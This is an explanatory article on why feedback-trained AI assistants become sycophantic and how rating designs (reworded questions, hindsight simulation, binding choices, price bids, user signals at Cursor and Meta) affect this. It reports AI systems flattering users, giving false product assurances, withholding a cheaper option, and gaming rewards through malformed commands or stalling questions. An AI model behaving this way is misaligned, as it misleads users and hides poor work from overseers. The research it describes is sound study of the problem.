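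The researchers next tried using the reward model to make a sycophantic assistant more truthful. They had the assistant write 4,096 answers about each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the kept answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have left about 25%. The reward model therefore discouraged sycophancy, but much less than it could have.

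Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was being trained with a reward model. The assistant became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, and Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2023 that earlier training probably contributed too. They also concluded that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

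A newer test suggests that the problem persists even when a company also asks for honesty. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a set of artificial requests to test a reward model trained explicitly to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Reward models also tend to score unexplained refusals above explained ones, which suggests that their scores can depart from raters' aims in ways other than rewarding flattery.

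### Flattery without human raters

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because somebody still has to tell the judge what to look for. To test how much this can matter, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then had Claude write a *rubric*, or set of grading instructions, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

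Some of the rubrics instructed the judge to favour agreement with the user. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had an opposite rubric, such as one that put accuracy above making the user feel good.

They trained a small Llama model separately with each rubric. For every request, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the eight. The requests came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the experiment didn't use the human choices in those data sets.

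After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 3,328 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Models trained to favour the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

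These effects are small, considering that one rubric told the judge to favour answers that never push back. The researchers had also picked values they expected to cause problems. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as the one for realistic expectations, reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach flattery without any human ratings, but it doesn't show how often companies' rubrics do so.

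### Is human feedback the main source?

Human feedback is probably one of several sources of flattery, and in small open models it doesn't seem to be the largest. The best evidence comes from models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Like InstructGPT, each was trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally on preference data. The table gives averages over the three models.

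| What the test measured | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery when giving personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Agreement with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Giving up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |

Most of the flattery in personal advice appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the largest late increases, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check rather than answers people preferred.

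Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text associated with sycophancy inside the models. Example answers and preference data were about equally sycophantic on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers. In all three cases, the four most sycophantic data sets consisted of example answers. Many of these involved invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The researchers conclude that developers' choices of example answers may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

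Human preferences could still have influenced some of those examples, because many were written by other AI models that had gone through preference training. A model that imitates a flattering assistant may learn what raters rewarded in that assistant without being trained on their ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the companies that made the other models don't publish their training data.

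A flat line in the table doesn't show that the ratings are unbiased either. In the lunch-delivery example, suppose that praise adds only 0.4 to the flattering answer's score instead of 0.8. The two answers then score the same, and training leaves the amount of flattery unchanged. But training on value in use would have cut it from 50% to 12%. If flattery does serve users worse, preference training that leaves it unchanged has failed to correct a fault that unbiased ratings would have reduced. Sharma, Tong and colleagues made this argument about Claude 2.

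Researchers disagree partly because they have measured different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the question came with a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". In another, the user objected after the model had answered.

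Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards suggested answers, more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these shifts but rarely their order. But when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often, including those that had learned only by imitation. Preference training then reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

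These results seem to conflict with the last row of the table, where text-prediction models gave up correct answers most often. The likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' simulated users offered arguments and citations as well as bare objections, and these easily sway a model that treats any claim in its context as evidence. Yao and colleagues also found that later training makes models much more confident in their first answers. A model may therefore change its answer less often while still giving the user's opinion as much weight as before.

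All of this evidence comes from small models. Commercial assistants such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have been trained far more on approval. In the formula, a heavier weight on approval would raise *b* and harder training would lower *β*. Either change would produce more flattery from the same ratings, so ratings could be a minor source of flattery in Tülu 3 and a major one in ChatGPT.

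Flattery can also increase after training has finished. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented and the messages were written to suit their profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. But an assistant that remembers how much the lunch-delivery woman wants to leave her job may be more likely to praise her plan than one that knows nothing about her, even if both learned from the same ratings.

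## Changing the question, the timing or the stakes of a rating

To try to separate usefulness from praise, a company can reword the question, train the raters, wait until they know how things turned out, hold them to their choices, or recruit people who need the answers for themselves. Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't separate the two.

### Rewording the question and training the raters

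Rewording a question is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested rewording with a simple computer game instead of chatbot answers. Participants learned the rules of the game, in which a delivery vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a map and earns the most for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One route might collect more points while the other headed sensibly for the destination, so a participant's preference could depend on whether they judged the points scored so far or the quality of the driving.

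The researchers measured the quality of the driving by its *regret*. For each move, they took the highest total points the vehicle could have achieved from its position and subtracted the highest total it could still achieve after the move, including the points from the move itself. A route without mistakes has a regret of zero.

Each of three groups of nine people saw a different question. The neutral one was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people's answers slightly towards the route with more points (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" shifted them slightly towards the route with less regret, but this second shift could be chance. The researchers then added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and asked ten new people which path they would "prefer to start with". They meant this to make people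 consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it made people pay significantly more attention to regret.

Teaching people a standard worked better. With practice and feedback, ten people learned to calculate points and ten learned to calculate something equivalent to regret. Both groups then followed their standard much more closely than untrained people did. But when the researchers taught new groups and then switched them to an unfamiliar spaceship game, only those taught to count points still followed their standard. Those taught about regret did no better than untrained people and reported more trouble concentrating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lesson had tired them out.

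These groups were very small, and the statistical tests compared individual judgements, about 50 from each person, so the results might not hold for other people. The participants also knew exactly how many points everything was worth, which people rating a business plan do not. Still, the findings fit what happened at Anthropic, where crowdworkers stopped favouring evasive answers after the company changed its instructions.

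Training raters also risks teaching them the company's opinions along with its standards. A rater who has learned that candid answers are better may pick them even for someone who needed comfort. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and others where people who believed they were teaching an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to give it better norms. If chatbot raters do this too, their ratings might favour more candour than they would choose for themselves.

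### An audit with invented numbers

A company can find out whether the wording of its rating question matters by asking two groups different questions about the same answers. Suppose it has 500 business plans, each with a flattering answer A and a candid answer B. It randomly divides 1,000 raters into two groups, and one rater from each group judges each pair. Of the raters asked "Which answer is better?", 58% pick A, compared with 49% of those asked "Which answer would you use?"

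The difference is 9 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

0.58 − 0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/500 + 0.49 × 0.51/500) = 0.09 ± 0.06

or about 3 to 15 points. Because chance decided who saw which question, the company can be fairly confident that the wording caused the difference.

This difference could matter a great deal in training. Under the assumptions used earlier for reward models, with *β* at 0.2, a 58% preference for flattery produces an assistant that flatters 83% of the time. The second group's 49% preference would produce one that flatters 45% of the time.

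But the audit wouldn't show that people use what they say they would use, because it involved no actual use. It also wouldn't show that most people would choose the candid answer, because the interval for the second group alone, about 45% to 53%, includes 50%.

The second group might not have had a preference. Raters who don't own a business may find it hard to say which answer they would use, and if many of them guess, the result will be close to 50% whatever they would do in real life. The company could check by repeating the question a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer much better picked the same side again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it slightly better. If the second group repeated its choices only about half the time, it was probably guessing.

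Consistent answers can mislead too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could answer the same way every time and still not be answering the question the company meant to ask. The company would have to ask people how they understood the words to find this out.

Because different people answered the two questions, the audit also provides little information about how many individuals would change their answer. The totals would be the same if 9% switched from A to B and nobody switched from B to A, or if 51% switched from A to B and 42% from B to A. Asking everyone both questions would settle this, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

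The company needs at least about 500 raters per group, which gives it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference, it would need about 4,400 per group. However many raters it hires, the company can't learn from the audit which answer serves people better. To learn that, someone has to check what happens after people receive each answer.

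### Rating after the outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be wrong to let people lose money on bad advice just to collect a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which an AI model makes up a plausible outcome and the rater sees it before judging. In the paper's main test, a chatbot in an online shop could see the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions. The customer couldn't see the features, had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and preferred to pay less.

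The method works as follows:

1. A large AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer and talks to chatbots in two shops.
2. On the basis of each conversation, the simulated customer buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. A *world model*, meaning a model that predicts what will happen, generates the outcome. For example, the customer learns that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B plays this part too.
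4. The simulated customer decides which shop gave the more satisfactory service.
5. The researchers use 10,000 such comparisons as preference data and train the chatbot on them.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgements the simulated customer made before learning the outcome. Neither kind of training used human ratings.

A small example shows why the timing matters. Say that a television meeting the requirement is worth 1 to a customer and one that doesn't is worth −1. If the conversation leaves her believing with probability *b* that the television meets it, she expects a value of

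*b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1

and a rating given at that moment will reflect this. The chatbot can raise the rating by raising *b*, truthfully or otherwise. If she rates after learning the outcome, *b* no longer matters. Her average rating depends on 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the real probability that the television meets her requirement. Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and a false assurance raises *b* to 0.95. The lie then earns 0.9 before the outcome and −0.4 after it.

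Something similar happened in training. The researchers scored each purchase for "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying one that met it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction was on a scale from −1 to 1. With one training method, the chatbot that learned from immediate judgements averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for true utility, while the one that learned from hindsight averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for true utility.

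In one conversation, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The product information didn't specify whether the cheapest one, at $953, could. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements said it could, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on judgements made in hindsight said this wasn't specified and recommended a $1,475 television that could play 3D films.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one. People received a requirement for a product, asked the chatbot questions from a short list, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. After a second rating, buyers could keep the product or return it.

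| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that had asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen no difference between the two chatbots, although one was leading many customers to buy the wrong product. The true utility figures are better evidence of this than the second ratings, because customers who have just learned that a product fails their one requirement will naturally rate the service lower.

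The shop, however, was an unusually good setting for hindsight, because customers couldn't check any claim before buying and afterwards learned the one fact that mattered. They were also role-playing, with no money at stake. When people discuss a quarrel with a friend, there may be no such fact to learn, and the study of Claude conversations found many users who thanked the assistant for false beliefs they still held.

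Some consequences also arrive much later than others. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging too early. Let each later step count *γ* times as much as the one before, let *R* be the difference between the best and worst thing that can happen in one step, and let the rater see *N* steps. What she has seen of the difference in value between two assistants is then within

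*γ*^(*N*+1) × *R*/(1 − *γ*)

of the full difference. If *γ* is 0.9 and *R* is 1, she could be wrong by up to 9 if *N* is 0, by 3.1 after ten steps and by 0.4 after 30. The woman with the lunch-delivery plan hears from the bank within a month, but by then she has hardly begun to find out whether the business makes money.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the world model will make mistakes but argue that these do less damage than a customer's mistaken hopes. They can keep the conversation out of the world model's instructions, so nothing the chatbot says affects the predicted outcome. The chatbot then gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, which predicted outcomes less accurately, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

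By this argument, the chatbot can't use persuasion to improve the outcome, but a wrong prediction of the outcome can still reward bad advice. In the television example, suppose the world model puts the probability of meeting the requirement at 0.7 when it is really 0.3. The simulated rating will then average 0.4 instead of −0.4, and training will teach the chatbot to sell that television. Similarly, if the world model predicted that a third of office workers usually sign up for lunch deliveries, training would teach the chatbot to give the flattering answer.

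Keeping the conversation out of the prediction is also harder when the user wants the chatbot's text itself, such as a confrontational letter to a brother. The world model needs the letter as input to predict how the brother will react. A chatbot might then learn to write letters for which the world model predicts a better reaction than the brother would actually have.

The simulated customers are another source of error. Liang and colleagues checked them by having 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The majority preferred the same shop as the AI in all ten, and the AI's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and taking the majority hides the people who disagreed. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked chatbots much as a whole population did but was poor at guessing one person's favourite.

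Other studies have found that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 AI models playing users with 451 people who did the same 165 tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users volunteered more information, complained less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. In *GAUGE* (2026), simulated users said they were satisfied with tasks that an automatic check had marked as failed. This still happened when a model from a different company played the users.

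The errors can also understate the assistant's performance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On moderately hard tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. A company can't correct for such errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, so it needs some real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

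A rating given in hindsight can be accurate about the outcome and still miss something important. In another of Liang and colleagues' conversations, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained in hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned from the outcome only that it met the requirement, not that the chatbot had withheld a cheaper option. By the researchers' measure, the purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. They also tried giving the simulated customer full information about every product, which a real customer would seldom have.

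### Making a choice count

Giving people a stake in a choice makes them more careful when they make it, before hindsight can show them what an answer led to. The simplest way to do this is to have them make several choices, then carry out one selected at random. The woman with the lunch-delivery plan might compare pairs of assistants on six parts of her project, knowing that a die roll will determine which choice is binding. She will then have only the assistant she picked for that part of the work. Since any choice could be binding, she has a reason to take each one seriously.

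This reduces hypothetical bias, and it is cheap because the company has to deliver only one choice in six. But the incentive to choose carefully shrinks as the chance that the choice is binding falls. If the better assistant is worth $5 more to her, a careless choice costs her 83 cents on average when that chance is one in six, but only 5 cents when it is one in a hundred. Conlon and Schwardmann used this method, with a small chance of the choice being carried out, when they asked people whether they wanted an AI's help with a decision.

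However, raising the stakes doesn't help people notice a missing wage bill. The hurried evaluators who judged answers about long stories earned more for being right, but they still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. And if most people do want the flattering assistant for themselves, they will still choose it when the choice is binding.

### Asking for a price

A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. The price people put on an answer can measure this if they have a reason to state it truthfully. If they had to pay whatever they said, they would name less than the answer was worth to them. The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* removes this incentive. A person states the most she would pay, and then a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays the price drawn and gets the product. Otherwise she pays nothing and goes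 without.

Suppose a week with a particular assistant is worth $3 to her. The table shows what she gains or loses with three bids.

| Price drawn | She bids $1 | She bids $3 | She bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Gains $2.50 | Gains $2.50 | Gains $2.50 |
| $2 | Misses the assistant ($0) | Gains $1 | Gains $1 |
| $4 | $0 | $0 | Loses $1 |

Bidding $3 is never worse than bidding another amount, whichever price comes up. If she bids less, she can miss a bargain, and if she bids more, she can end up paying more than the assistant is worth to her.

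Participants in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) bid real money for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that would earn them 50 cents if they succeeded. Any payment came out of a sum the researchers had given them. Leaving aside the effort involved, a bid of 25 cents makes sense for someone who expects to succeed at least half the time. The bid measures how much someone is prepared to rely on the tool, but not whether that trust is justified.

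Many studies use the same procedure without collecting the money. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid up to $15 to use an AI's text, but the researchers did not carry out any of the purchases and advise treating the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

Even a hypothetical price may improve training data, because it distinguishes a trivial preference from an important one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which two models answer three requests. On one request, the first model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. On the other two, the second model has slightly better style, worth 0.2 each time. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first model's improvement is worth 100 and the second's total only 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only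 which response is preferred can always find the best model, because the same preferences can reflect very different values.

They therefore asked five people to put a price on the improvement in each of more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The people reported that this took them about 6% to 10% longer than just picking the better answer. If *w* is the price of moving from answer A to answer B, the reward model learns scores that make

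(*r*(B) − *r*(A) − *w*)²

as small as possible on average. The scores then reflect how much better people found B, and not just how often they preferred it.

The researchers trained one model on the prices (with a version of this formula that skips the separate reward model) and another only on which answer people preferred. On new pairs of answers, the two models favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison was weighted by its price, the model trained on prices did better (56.7% compared with 52.8%). It did worse where the answers differed mainly in style (55.6% compared with 66.7%).

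Asking raters how much they would pay for a response might help against flattery if people like praise but wouldn't pay much for it. Whitfill and Slocum did not test that, and some people may value encouragement highly. A price also doesn't correct a rater's mistakes, since someone who hasn't noticed that a business plan omits wages will not pay extra for the answer that mentions them. In the gambling experiments, people setting a price tended to start from the sum of money in front of them, so a business plan that promises large profits might attract a higher price for that reason alone.

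### Choices compared with written instructions

Instead of rating answers, people could tell an AI what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with letting the AI learn from people's choices. In an online experiment, 267 people in the United States made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices.

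The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy only the written instructions, and had both predict the person's new choices. A bonus depended on one lottery drawn at random from the person's own new choices or the AI's choices on their behalf, so everyone had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

The copy given the person's choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the copy given instructions and 65% for a copy given no information about the person. Two well-selected choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did, but two easy ones were not.

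People had difficulty describing what they wanted, which seems to explain most of the gap. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's 13 choices, another copy that read them predicted 73% correctly. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People also didn't know which method suited them. When they had to decide which copy could choose for them, only 56% of those for whom one copy did better picked that copy, which is not detectably better than guessing.

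These results favour choices over written instructions, but only by three percentage points. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%. The test also favoured choices somewhat, because the researchers judged both methods by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If the woman with the lunch-delivery plan keeps choosing flattery and regrets it, an AI that learns from her choices will predict them well and keep flattering her, whereas a written request for criticism might stop it. Ellis and Huang say that impatience and the wish to make a good impression could cause choices and instructions to differ in other settings.

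Their experiment also didn't compare choices with ratings, or real stakes with imaginary ones. But it suggests that a company shouldn't rely only on asking people to describe their ideal assistant. In PRISM, too, people's stated priorities barely helped predict which answers they would rate higher.

An assistant can learn from choices people make to teach it or from behaviour they never meant as feedback. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found various ways of tailoring an AI to them. Methods based on deliberate judgements averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods based on inferences from information such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

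### Whose problem it is

All of these methods can use people who bring their own problem or people who play the part of a user. Role-playing works best when the user's aims can be stated in a sentence. Liang and colleagues' participants didn't need an 8K television, but they could tell whether they had bought one. Role-playing worked much less well for the conversations Numaya and colleagues studied, where outsiders were poor at guessing what users had liked.

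People who bring their own problem know better than an annotator what they want, but they are more likely to hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. The lunch-delivery woman knows how much she can afford to lose and how badly she wants to leave her job, while an annotator has to guess. But she also believes her own sign-up figure, which an annotator who has run a small business might doubt.

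A company could measure this by having 300 people each bring a plan and choose between two answers. An experienced stranger would choose between the same two answers after reading a paragraph by the plan's owner about their aims. If owners picked the flattering answer more often, it might have fooled them, or the strangers might have missed something about what the owners needed. Showing both groups the costs missing from the answer and asking again would help distinguish these explanations. If the owners then switched and the strangers didn't, the flattery had probably hidden a fault that the owners cared about.

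### Costs, biases and suitable tasks

| Design | Main cost | Likely bias | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | A few hundred raters for an audit | People may read the new words in an unintended way | Any task, as a first check |
| Training raters | Hours of teaching, and tired raters | Raters may adopt the company's opinions | Checking code, sources or calculations |
| Simulated hindsight | Building and testing a world model | The model's errors, and whatever the outcome leaves out | Purchases and bookings, where the facts are on record |
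| Real hindsight | Weeks of waiting, and people who drop out | Luck, and faults that nobody discovers | Repairs, applications and other tasks with a clear result |
| A choice that may be binding | Supplying the chosen assistant | Favours what people want now | Picking an assistant for a project |
| A price that people may have to pay | Money, and time to explain the rules | Richer people can bid more | Measuring how much a feature matters |
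| Raters with their own problem | Recruitment and protecting privacy | Raters share the user's mistaken beliefs | Personal advice, and writing in one's own name |

The designs can be combined, but a company that changes several things at once won't know which change mattered. If paid annotators approve the flattering answer immediately and customers reject it a month later, the difference could come from the person, the stakes or the passage of time. To separate these, the company would need some customers who rate immediately and some annotators who learn the outcome, all judging the same pairs of answers. It would also need a group that rates twice without learning anything in between, because people change some of their ratings anyway.

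## Training on what users do

Companies can also train on what their users do instead of asking for ratings. A programmer who keeps a suggested line of code has relied on it, and the company didn't have to recruit her or explain a rating scale. But people also act for reasons unrelated to the quality of an answer, and training can teach an assistant to exploit those reasons instead of giving better answers.

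### What companies can record

| Signal | When it arrives | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggested code | Within seconds | How and when the editor displays the suggestion |
| Keeping the code | After 30 seconds to an hour or so | The length of the suggestion, and whether the programmer has tested it yet |
| Continuing a conversation | Within minutes | An unfinished task, an argument, or a question at the end of the answer |
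| Pressing a heart or a thumb | Usually at once, but for very few answers | The topic, the user's mood, and whether the conversation is ending |
| Coming back | After days or weeks | Habit, free time and competing products |

Users rely on code when they accept or keep it. A heart reaction shows only that a user approves of an answer, although that user has a real use for it.

Even the signals closest to reliance depend on more than the model. GitHub Copilot suggests code inside a programmer's editor. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), its developers at Microsoft describe an experiment in which two groups of programmers had the same model, but for one group the editor stopped repeating suggestions the programmer had ignored. That group dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, which, looking at dismissals alone, would have seemed like an improvement in the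 model.

Programmers can also keep less code while accepting about as many suggestions. When the developers replaced two older models with a single new one, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (the 2.9% rise could easily be due to chance), but the amount of accepted text still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. The measure counts characters, so part of the fall could come from shorter suggestions. Before releasing the model, the developers changed how the editor displayed its suggestions, and after that the fall was no longer statistically detectable.

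Whether a user returns is the slowest signal and the hardest to trace to any one answer. If the woman with the lunch-delivery plan opens her assistant on Tuesday, the reason could be something it wrote on Monday, something it wrote three weeks ago, or a dull evening. At Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later activity (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). Brief interest in many subjects seemed to predict more activity, but once they accounted for how many pictures each person had seen, it predicted less. Saving pictures still predicted more activity after that adjustment.

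Findings about user behaviour may not carry over from one product to another. Pinterest users came back sooner after longer visits, but *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that people who had very long conversations with Zo, an early Microsoft chatbot, later had fewer conversations. Both results are correlations, but a company that assumed long visits make users return would have been wrong about one of these products.

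### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, has trained directly on its users' acceptances. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

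0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only if *p* is above 25%. The penalty is essential. If acceptances earned a point and rejections cost nothing, the highest-scoring model would interrupt programmers constantly. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the suggestion's size.

The company releases a version, collects reactions to it and trains the next one, all within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. That is an improvement for them, although acceptance doesn't show that the code worked.

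Someone also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spent twelve seconds checking a long suggestion and then accepted it, the model would be trained not to make suggestions like that.

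Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also became 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users too.

They also describe two failures. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples with malformed commands, which are commands to read a file or run a program that Composer issues in the wrong format. Training then made malformed commands more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because they avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures.

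The other failure was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a question instead of editing carried no penalty. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but Composer increasingly asked questions to put off risky edits, and the share of replies that included an edit began to fall steeply. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

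In both cases, the model learned a way of doing nothing that scored better than trying and failing. The Tab model's reward also favours doing nothing when users are unlikely to accept a suggestion, but its designers intended this.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and won't put up with them. This is plausible for code, which often visibly fails, but less convincing for advice. When Bo and colleagues gave students a sycophantic chatbot, most of those students did not notice anything wrong with it, even though it barely helped them improve their programs.

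### Hearts at Meta

Meta tried something similar with a general assistant. Users of Meta AI can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, first checked whether users who give hearts are more likely to return. They compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the assistant on the first day.

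When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a user would still be active were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These links are weak. If 20 out of 100 people would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds means that about 21 would, and hearts are so rare that ten percentage points is a huge difference. Also, people who like an assistant from the start probably both give hearts and come back. So the result doesn't show that redesigning an assistant to earn more hearts would bring more people back.

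The researchers then trained a reward model on a million answers from real conversations. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the answer and whether it had received a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers included extra examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. The model learned to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. On new conversations, it scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

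Unlike the reward models described earlier, this one wasn't trained on pairs of answers to the same message. A heart might therefore reflect an easy question or a cheerful user more than a good answer. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in an older Anthropic preference dataset. A reward model trained on the separated answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. But crowdworkers had judged every answer in that dataset against an alternative, so the test doesn't rule out that users' moods and topics distort real hearts.

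The model predicted hearts very well. The researchers used it to score ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta tested these versions on users. However, the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give those a heart, and filtering the data hardly helped.

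Finally, they trained three versions of the assistant using a reward that combined hearts with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in how much weight hearts had. They assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million messages for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,280 |
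| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

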